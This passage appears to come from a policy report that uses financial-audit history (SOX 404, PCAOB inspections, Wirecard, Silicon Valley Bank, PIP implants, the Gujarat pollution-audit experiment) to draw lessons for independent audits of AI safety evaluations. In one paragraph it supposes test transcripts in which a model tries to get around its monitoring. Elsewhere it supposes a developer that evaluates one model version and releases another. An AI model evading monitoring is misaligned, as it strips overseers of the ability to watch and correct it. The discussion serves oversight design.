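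Companies also spend money on their own staff and software. A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti put the average internal cost of Sarbanes-Oxley compliance at about $700,000 for companies with a single location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. Small companies pay less in total but more in proportion to their size. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that the 2007 standard had not fixed this, though they note that the benefit can still exceed a disproportionate cost.

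Whether costs are still rising is disputed. Protiviti's surveys show internal costs roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. But one audit committee member told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and audit fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials responded that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed.

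### How well the auditors did their work

Part I.A of each PCAOB inspection report lists the audits in which, in the inspectors' view, the auditor signed an opinion on the accounts, the controls or both without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits on that list at the six largest firms:

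| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined rate for the Big Four had been 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Smaller firms do much worse. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimates the 2024 rate at 39% for all inspected firms and 61% for the unaffiliated firms that the PCAOB inspects only every three years.

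An auditor can reach the right opinion even when the audit is deficient. In 2023, inspectors reviewed 59 EY audits and listed 22 as deficient. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that EY changed its opinion on controls to adverse at two of those companies as a result. After the 2024 inspection, EY added material weaknesses to its control reports on two more companies. Some of the other opinions may also have been wrong. Inspectors can see the auditor's papers and the company's public filings but not the company's own books, so they often cannot tell whether the auditor missed a weakness.

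The rates are also weak evidence about the average audit, because inspectors choose most audits for their risk. In 2024, the PCAOB expected to list about 19% of the audits it had picked at random and 37% of those picked for risk, but the year before, the two rates were almost the same, at 39% and 40%. Inspectors also review only parts of each audit, so they can miss deficiencies elsewhere.

The random sample at any one firm is tiny. EY's 2025 inspection included 12 randomly chosen audits, none of which had a serious deficiency. If 22% of all EY's audits had a serious deficiency, a random sample of 12 would still include none about 5% of the time.

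The drop from 20% to 8% at the Big Four is suspiciously steep. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. He puts the odds of so large a drop by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer suspects that inspectors' findings may have been removed before publication. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and audit firms can challenge draft findings in private. The PCAOB published no explanation with the latest results, although it had published a staff analysis of the improvement with the previous year's.

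Kramer admits that this is speculation. The 1 in 14,000 probability makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the drop could also have come from a change in which audits the inspectors chose or how strictly they judged them. The PCAOB cautions against comparing years. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart because the drafts are confidential. An oversight body for AI auditors could reduce this doubt by publishing its results for randomly chosen audits separately and disclosing how many draft findings it dropped.

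### Is the law worth its cost?

At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Ann Wagner called the auditor's attestation "a major obstacle" for many small companies and said it can cost more than $1 million a year (Ho, 2025, *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*). Allen (2025) testified at the same hearing that attestation may reduce innovation at young companies, and that this harm may not depend on their size. If so, an exemption based on size would miss some of the companies that attestation hurts. Iliev's finding on market values also supports the critics.

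Critics of Section 404 can also point to the low rate of warnings. In *The ineffectiveness of internal controls reporting*, the legal scholar Ribstein (2011) doubted that the reduction in fraud was worth the cost, and cited Rice and Weber's results as better evidence than anecdotes about individual scandals. Those results weaken the claim that control reports protect investors, but they could equally support tougher audits, since a test that misses most of the cases that matter may need to be improved rather than abolished.

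*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) offers evidence that defenders of the law can cite. It estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that those wrongly reporting effective controls lost $719 million in operating performance because they left their weaknesses unrepaired. By its estimate, the failure to disclose these weaknesses also delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

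Adding the two losses together would be wrong. The $935 million fall came late, so it mainly changed which investors bore the loss, because people who bought during the delay paid too much to those who sold. The relevant comparison is between $388 million and $719 million, and both figures are uncertain. No auditor had examined these companies' controls, so the researchers had to infer which companies were misreporting. Bad management could also cause both weak controls and poor performance, in which case an attestation would not have prevented the whole loss.

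The $388 million covers only audit fees. GAO's analysis of a 2013 survey suggests that auditors' fees made up almost half of total Section 404 costs at companies subject to attestation. If exempt companies saved as much internally as they did on fees, their total saving would be about $780 million, slightly more than the lost performance. The real saving is probably smaller, because exempt companies still have to assess their own controls. Nobody has measured it, so it remains unclear whether the exemption was worthwhile.

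Attestation may also prevent errors by making staff more careful because they know an auditor will check their work. Several audit committee members told GAO that it brings discipline, and most respondents to Protiviti's surveys from 2019 to 2021 named better controls as one of its main benefits. These are the opinions of people who run or oversee the controls, and prevented errors can't be counted. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed research across several disciplines. They found that financial reporting seemed to have improved since the Act, but that the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak and its net effect on welfare was unclear. The later studies have not changed these conclusions much.

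Researchers have good figures for how often a warning came before a restatement, and reasonable figures for audit fees. They do not know what share of all material weaknesses auditors find, or how many errors the prospect of an audit prevents. They know least about large, long-established companies, because none are exempt and so there is nothing to compare them with. The SEC's 2026 proposal to exempt companies with floats of up to $2 billion would create a much better comparison group.

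Researchers studying attestations of AI evaluations would have less evidence to start with. Almost all the evidence on whether control reports gave a timely warning exists because companies must publicly correct material errors in their accounts. Without a similar duty to correct system cards that misreport evaluations, researchers could not calculate even an equivalent of the 32.4% figure.

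## Wirecard, Silicon Valley Bank and PIP implants: attestations that missed the problem

Individual failures can show how auditors miss problems, which counts of missed weaknesses rarely explain. At the payments company Wirecard, the auditor's evidence came from the company or from firms that did business with it. Silicon Valley Bank's auditor gave an opinion on a narrower question than many readers had in mind. The certifier of PIP breast implants approved the manufacturer's quality system without testing the implants.

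### Wirecard's evidence and where it came from

Wirecard, a German company in the DAX 30 share index, processed card payments for shops and websites. It was not subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so its auditor, EY, gave an opinion on the accounts but did not have to attest separately to the internal controls. EY approved the accounts without reservation for about a decade.

On paper, a business called third-party acquiring produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. Wirecard referred merchants to partner companies in Dubai, the Philippines and Singapore. The partners processed the card payments, kept a commission and owed Wirecard the rest of the fees. Most of that money supposedly went into escrow accounts, which a trustee held as security against losses the partners might suffer,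 for example from refunds. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), the trustee confirmed a single balance each quarter, without listing any transactions, and Wirecard's accountants entered the new figure in the books.

EY therefore had to establish that the partners had really processed these payments and that the escrow money was really in a bank. In 2021 a German parliamentary inquiry had a team from another audit firm read EY's working papers. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021) lists the main evidence that EY gathered on this business from 2015 to 2017:

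| What EY wanted to know | Evidence in its files | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Were the partners reliable? | Memos on why Wirecard had chosen them | Wirecard's chief operating officer |
| Were they financially sound? | Unaudited summary figures | The partners |
| How many payments did they process? | Unsigned Excel and PDF statements | The partners |
| Did payments run through their systems? | Screenshots of test purchases | The partners' systems |
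| How much did they owe Wirecard? | Balance confirmations | The partners |
| How much was in escrow? | Balance confirmations | The trustee |
| Had Wirecard received any money? | Bank statements | Wirecard's own banking subsidiary |

EY also had its forensic specialists search outside databases, and its auditors visited one partner a year. But most of the evidence came from Wirecard or from companies with a stake in its business. If the partners and the trustee were helping people inside Wirecard, all these documents could be consistent and still be false.

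EY had noticed the risk. For the 2014 audit, it asked the forensic specialists to check whether the partners existed, which Rödl & Partner call unusual in an ordinary audit. One partner, PayEasy in Manila, accounted for about 13% of Wirecard's revenue that year. On March 9, 2015, an EY employee in the Philippines reported that PayEasy had left the address Wirecard had supplied, that the building's managers did not know where it had gone, and that its website did not work. On March 13, the employee added that PayEasy was still on the Philippine company register, but the registry could not confirm it was active and had no filings from it after 2011.

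The EY employee sent that message at 7:26 a.m. At 9:27, someone signing as PayEasy's financial controller emailed Wirecard's chief operating officer, saying that the registry had not yet digitised the company's old paper records. The email went to Wirecard's chief financial officer and then, at 9:58, to EY, whose team put it in the file and recorded "no objections." Rödl & Partner found no sign that anyone at EY checked the explanation, and it considered the email evidence only from Wirecard because it had reached EY through Wirecard's executives.

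EY's files contained other warnings. A third-party company unknown to EY's team had paid €23 million of what PayEasy owed, and an auditor noted this but recorded no further work. A credit agency put the 2016 revenue of Al Alam, the Dubai partner, at $3 million, while Al Alam reported several hundred million. A company secretary at one partner had the same name and identity number as a person who had signed a balance confirmation for the trustee.

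These clues look more obvious in hindsight, and Rödl & Partner passed no judgment on EY's audits as a whole. EY's staff asked whether a major partner existed, got a worrying answer, and then accepted reassurance from people with a motive to give it, so they don't seem to have been simply lazy. When Wirecard's banking subsidiary used an outside payment processor, EY was stricter and obtained an independent report on that processor's controls. Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY considered doing the same for the Asian partners.

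The 2018 audit had the same flaw. According to Rödl & Partner's addendum on it, quoted by The Irish Times, EY had apparently validated the revenue "only indirectly through balance confirmations" from the partners and the trustee. *EY Under Fire for Wirecard Accounting* (Anderson, 2020) reported that EY also failed to request statements from the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion.

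### What KPMG could not verify

In October 2019, after the Financial Times published allegations of fictitious revenue, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG tried to trace transactions to their origin, which is more than an ordinary audit requires. It asked for the escrow accounts' bank statements for 2016 to 2018 but never received them. KPMG was told that the trustee, which had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019, no longer answered inquiries. Wirecard delivered some other documents months late, almost all as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate.

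KPMG verified €85 million of payments from the partners into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. For about €1 billion more, it had only the trustee's balance confirmations. In April 2020, it reported that it could not say whether the revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed.

By then the escrow money had supposedly moved to two other banks under a new trustee. KPMG visited the banks, and an employee at one branch said the money was held for Wirecard. EY later passed on scans of written confirmations from both banks. KPMG still did not consider the matter settled, because it wanted written confirmation directly from the responsible department at each bank, which the pandemic had delayed.

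KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and their totals matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%. It found no significant reason to doubt the data at that stage, but stressed that its analysis was unfinished and would not support conclusions about earlier years. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later concluded that the partner business probably did not exist. The close match could not establish that the transactions were real, because the same people could have invented both sets of records.

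On June 18, 2020, Wirecard disclosed that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in the trust accounts and that there were signs of spurious confirmations, according to BTW Media. Four days later, it announced that the money was missing, according to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. It filed for insolvency on June 25. Investigators in the Philippines found that the money had never reached the two banks there, according to PYMNTS's *EY Says Wirecard Gave False Statements During 2019 Audit*.

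KPMG publicly reported what it had been unable to verify, though it did not expose the fraud. An investigator eager to reach a conclusion could easily have accepted the scans and matching totals.

Almost three years later, in 2023, Germany's audit watchdog fined EY's German firm €500,000 for breaches of professional duty in the 2016 to 2018 audits and barred it for two years from taking on new clients "of public interest," as Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reported. EY could keep its existing clients. Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*. The loss of business may have hurt EY more than these penalties. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) names Commerzbank, DWS and KfW among the audit clients that left,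 and reports that EY had won no significant new ones. EY maintains that its auditors were deceived and acted professionally and in good faith.

Someone auditing an AI evaluation could repeat EY's mistake by relying on logs that the developer's evaluation team exports and a testing contractor chosen by the developer confirms. The two documents would agree, but both would come from parties that want the model to pass. A cloud provider's usage records for the same dates, if sent straight to the auditor, would be closer to a real bank statement. A developer that runs its own data centres may have no such outside record, and an auditor who can't get independent evidence should say so in the report, as KPMG did.

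### Silicon Valley Bank and the question KPMG answered

On February 24, 2023, KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, its audit client since 1994. On March 8, the bank announced that it was trying to raise emergency capital. Within 48 hours, depositors tried to withdraw more than $140 billion, and the bank failed on March 10. Signature Bank, another KPMG client, failed 11 days after KPMG signed its audit, as Weil and Eaglesham (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal.

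Unlike EY's opinions on Wirecard, KPMG's report on Silicon Valley Bank was an attestation under Section 404. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes KPMG's statements that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects, the financial position" of the bank and that the bank had maintained effective internal control over financial reporting. Neither statement is a judgment on whether the bank was well run. KPMG's lead partner on the audit told the Senate staff that assessing a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy" was not the firm's responsibility.

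A bank in serious danger can publish accurate accounts. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that yields $1.50 a year. If interest rates then rise to 4%, nobody will pay more than about $80 for the bond. Accounting rules nevertheless let a bank that intends to hold a bond until it matures keep it on the balance sheet at roughly its original cost. This is reasonable as long as the bank can wait ten years, but if its depositors want their money this week, it has to sell at about $80. An auditor can correctly confirm that the bank applied the rules even when a week of heavy withdrawals would make it collapse.

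Auditors must also assess whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business over the next year, and include a "going concern" warning in their opinion if there is, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG stands by audits of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* (2023). KPMG gave no such warning about Silicon Valley Bank. It had gone through a list of 64 risks that could signal trouble and initially decided that none applied, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025). The Senate staff concluded that at least six did apply and that KPMG knew about them.

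This is the weakest part of KPMG's work. Acknowledging a risk on the list could have led the auditors to look harder at the bank and write down why they expected it to survive, without amounting to a public warning. KPMG's US chief, Paul Knopp, said that the firm had considered all the facts available at the time and that "market-driven events" in the following days caused the failures. KPMG also pointed out to the Senate staff that the bank's regulators had considered it unlikely to fail. Those are fair points about the outcome, since few people predicted such a fast run, but they don't explain why KPMG acknowledged none of the 64 risks. Auditors also have a practical reason to be cautious about publicly questioning a bank's survival, because doing so could start a run.

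KPMG could also have mentioned the danger under "critical audit matters," the part of a US public company's audit report that describes issues in the accounts requiring especially difficult judgment. KPMG used this part to discuss potential losses on loans but left out the falling value of the bonds and the unreliable deposits that brought the bank down, according to Fox Business' *Auditors didn’t flag risks building up in banks*.

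Depositors and investors took a clean opinion to mean that the bank was sound, while the auditors regarded much of what threatened it as outside their job. That is a better criticism than calling the opinion false, which would go too far. The Senate staff took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards, and they acknowledged that no regulator's assessment had blamed it for the failures. They complained that KPMG had faced "no meaningful consequences." It had billed nearly $20 million for its 2022 audits of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, the last of which failed in May 2023.

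An auditor of a safety evaluation would face the same difficulty. While checking whether a developer followed its biology protocol, the auditor might see test transcripts in which the model tries to get around its monitoring. The protocol doesn't cover that behaviour, so a clean opinion on the biology claim could be accurate, but readers who later learned what the auditor had seen would be entitled to feel misled. An attestation standard for AI could require auditors to report serious dangers they come across outside the scope of their work, at least to the developer's board and a regulator. It would have to set a high threshold for seriousness, or auditors would protect themselves by reporting everything.

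### PIP's quality system and its silicone

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. European law allowed it to sell the implants only after a "notified body," a private firm authorised to certify medical devices, had approved its quality system. PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which assessed the quality system and the implants' design file and returned periodically to audit the factory. PIP itself then declared that its implants met the legal requirements.

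*Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out the facts of the PIP case. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises eight times between November 1998 and November 2008. It announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests on the implants. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants.

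Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came out. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). She argued that if the inspectors had checked delivery notes and invoices, they would have found that PIP was not using approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the directive on medical devices required of a notified body.

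The EU court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. This offers little protection against competent fraud, because a certifier that sees only what the manufacturer has prepared is unlikely to find such evidence. The court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left national courts to decide when patients can claim damages from them (Palmer and Campbell, *Defective medical devices*, 2017).

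National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it and that inspecting the implants themselves was not its job.

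PIP did not follow its own procedure, so it would be a weak defence for its certifier to say that it attested only to the procedure and not to the product. The approved design called for medical-grade silicone, but the factory used something else. Chemically testing a few implants, or comparing silicone purchases with the number of implants sold, would have given evidence about whether the quality system operated as written. TÜV Rheinland's visits left the most important control largely untested. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

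The equivalent fraud in AI would be to evaluate one version of a model and release another. An auditor could interview staff, read the protocol and inspect genuine logs without noticing, because they would all concern the tested version. But AI models are much easier to sample than implants. An auditor could open an ordinary customer account and re-run part of the evaluation on the released model without telling the developer. Public versions usually have extra safeguards, so the scores would not be directly comparable, and the auditor would still need inside access to resolve any discrepancy. Even so, a developer that expected such checks would find it riskier to swap the model.

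### The allegations against Delve

A 2026 dispute concerns attestations much closer to the AI industry. Business customers often ask a technology company for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm attests to the company's security controls, such as its procedure for removing the accounts of departing employees. The firm may have to examine whether the controls worked over several months. Collecting the evidence is tedious, so start-ups sell software to help. One of them, Delve, founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to get companies through compliance in days. It told Inc. in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers.

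In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver, whose employer was a Delve client, published allegations in *Delve* based partly on a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that Delve gave clients pre-filled evidence, that audit conclusions were generated before the observation periods ended, and that reports marked controls as effective although evidence for some was missing.

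Delve denies the claims. It says it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Templates are common in compliance work, and a security policy template is harmless if the company adopts and follows the policy. But a pre-written record of a meeting or test that never took place would be fabricated evidence.

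If the allegations are true, the failure would resemble Wirecard's, except that a software supplier would have produced the unreliable evidence for many companies at once. Delve's reply also raises the question of what the accounting firms did. An auditor who signs a report is responsible for testing the evidence, whoever prepared it, and some of these alleged faults would be easy to catch. For example, if a report covers a period ending in August, a conclusion drafted in June cannot be based on all the evidence it needs. A regulator could check for this fault in attestations of AI evaluations by comparing the date when the auditor first drafted its conclusion with the dates of the test runs.

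## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

Wirecard, Silicon Valley Bank and PIP each paid the firm that checked them. So did Enron, the energy company whose collapse helped bring about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to a U.S. Senate report on Enron's board, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

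Some of the consulting concerned transactions that Andersen's auditors then had to judge. For instance, Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on deals with partnerships that Enron kept off its books. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit," and most of its directors saw no problem with it. According to Fox News (2015), Andersen estimated in February 2001 that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and decided that the risks of keeping the client were manageable. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron work.

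None of this proves that Andersen stayed quiet to protect its fees. But its staff had many misgivings about Enron's accounting, and Enron's directors told Senate investigators that they never heard about them. At a hearing, a senator asked Robert Jaedicke, the chairman of Enron's audit committee, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, because "they would not last very long if they did that."

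Andersen gave up its US licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over its handling of the Enron audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the firm never recovered, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

### The rules after Enron

Congress responded by banning audit firms from selling their audit clients several other services, including bookkeeping, financial software design, internal auditing and legal work. Audit firms can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. Section 301 of the Act also made the audit committee, instead of the executives, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor.

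Under the rules described in the SEC's *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003), the partner who leads an audit and the one who reviews it must leave the client after five years and stay away for another five. Other senior partners on the audit must leave after seven years and stay away for two. If a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting, the firm generally can't audit that client until a year has passed. Partners may not earn bonuses for selling other services to a company they audit, and companies must publish what they pay their auditor for each type of work.

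These rules stop auditors from checking their own firm's consulting work and make it harder for an annoyed executive to replace them. But the client still chooses and pays the auditor, and an audit firm can keep the same client for decades as long as its partners rotate. KPMG had audited Silicon Valley Bank for 29 years when the bank failed.

### A pollution audit that cost less than the measurements

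In every audit market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of, the client hired the auditor directly. So they worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to set up a market where the client didn't (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants in the study had to hire and pay a private audit firm to do this. The auditor visited the plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The written rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false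 reports.

Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

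1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning. These "back-checks" covered the same pollutants at the same places in the plant, and the colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves.
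4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The less accurate half earned 35,000 or 40,000 rupees per audit and the more accurate half earned 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare the colleges' measurements with reports from auditors who did not know their work might be checked.

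### False readings just under the limit

Gujarat's limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. When plants hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit. Only 7% exceeded the limit, compared with 59% of the back-checks.

Actual pollution levels don't explain why so many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, since only 19% of the back-checks were in that range. The back-checks would have clustered there too if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

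The reform reduced the clustering and brought the auditors' reports much closer to the back-checks. The figures for all pollutants below are regression estimates.

| | Plant hired the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, by back-checkers | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, by auditors | 85% | 67% |
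| All pollutants within the limit, by back-checkers | 56% | 62% |
| Excess of compliant readings in the audits | 29 points | 5 points |

The excess of compliant readings fell by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported far too many particle readings just under the limit.

Audit firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the reform, so the result isn't explained by better auditors volunteering for the reformed system. There were nine such firms in the first year and 15 in the second. Their reported pollution levels also fell short of the back-checks by less under the reform. The estimated improvement is similar to that in the full sample, but in this smaller sample it could be due to chance.

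### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at the plants. Plants in the reformed group emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. For organic pollution in wastewater, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

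A few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed a lot to this result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had bad records and high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was much more likely to take severe action against them. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Most plants over the limit therefore had little reason to change, even when their reports were accurate. Honest attestations of AI evaluations would have the same weakness if developers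 faced no consequences for bad ones.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they acknowledge that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Why the four parts can't be separated

Every plant in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few to produce a clear answer.

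The evidence about individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and the mix of participating audit firms also changed that year. Auditors of ordinary plants reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently been back-checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

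The researchers also argue that each part of the reform would do little alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the extra money instead of spending it on measurements. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would choose whom to hire. And a randomly assigned auditor may not take the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. The argument is convincing, but it is a theory about incentives. A government that adopts only the central pool cannot expect an 80% fall in false reports.

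### What AI evaluators depend on

AI developers choose the outsiders who examine their models, and some developers pay them. The Business Index's newsletter article *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the customers of a growing industry.

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access to the model, which the developer can give to one evaluator and refuse another. Long tasks on a frontier model can be expensive to run, so a group funded by charitable grants may still need free computing credits from the developer. Even if an evaluator's current contract guarantees payment whatever the findings, the developer decides whether to offer another.

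Staff moves can also weaken an evaluator's independence, because AI developers and evaluators want to hire many of the same people. A researcher who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the evaluator takes none of its money. The SEC's one-year cooling-off rule addresses this problem in accounting, but a year may be too short in AI, where a developer's employees can hold shares worth far more than an evaluator's salary.

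Outside funding can also create pressure in the opposite direction. Donors who fund a group because they worry about dangerous AI may be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones. Nobody seems to have tested how much either pressure affects evaluators' conclusions, and the Gujarat results can't be used to estimate it.

### A market with a handful of clients

An honest auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client could look for another among hundreds. An evaluator of frontier models might have only five possible clients, and could lose them all if it became known for harsh reports. The case for a central pool is therefore stronger than it was in Gujarat. But a pool funded voluntarily by five developers would have a similar problem, because the largest contributor could threaten to leave.

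Congress avoided this problem when it set up the PCAOB. Public companies fund most of its budget through a compulsory fee proportional to their market value, so no company can withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection. A similar levy could pay the auditors of AI developers, although it might have to be based on revenue or computing spending, because some developers are not publicly traded.

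Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can judge a biological-weapons evaluation, and each needs security arrangements to protect the information it sees. But even a random draw between two qualified evaluators would prevent the developer from picking the friendlier one.

Back-checks also work better with many small audits than with a few large ones. A Gujarat team with 15 plants makes 45 visits a year, so it could expect back-checks on about nine of them. An AI auditor might do three engagements a year. If a regulator had a 20% chance of re-checking each one, the auditor would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of going the whole year unchecked. The regulator could instead re-check a fifth of the steps within every engagement, such as individual scores or the match between a log and a model version.

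Rechecking an auditor's work should be feasible for claims about procedure, since two competent people ought to agree on whether a log shows ten attempts or five. It would be less useful for judgments of whether a test was well designed, because those can't be checked by repeating a measurement, such as taking a second water sample.

Reputation might partly make up for the small number of clients. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, presumably because a well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal. They add that recent American history suggests these incentives aren't enough without regulatory oversight. Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, is an example.

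### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, after several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included staff of the evaluators Transluce, METR, FAR.AI and SecureBio, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. They ask every frontier developer to accept at least five conditions:

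- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The developer may delay publication only for a limited time, to remove material that is sensitive for reasons such as security or privacy.
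- Developers should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and funding arrangements should assure evaluators that they will still have money afterwards.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

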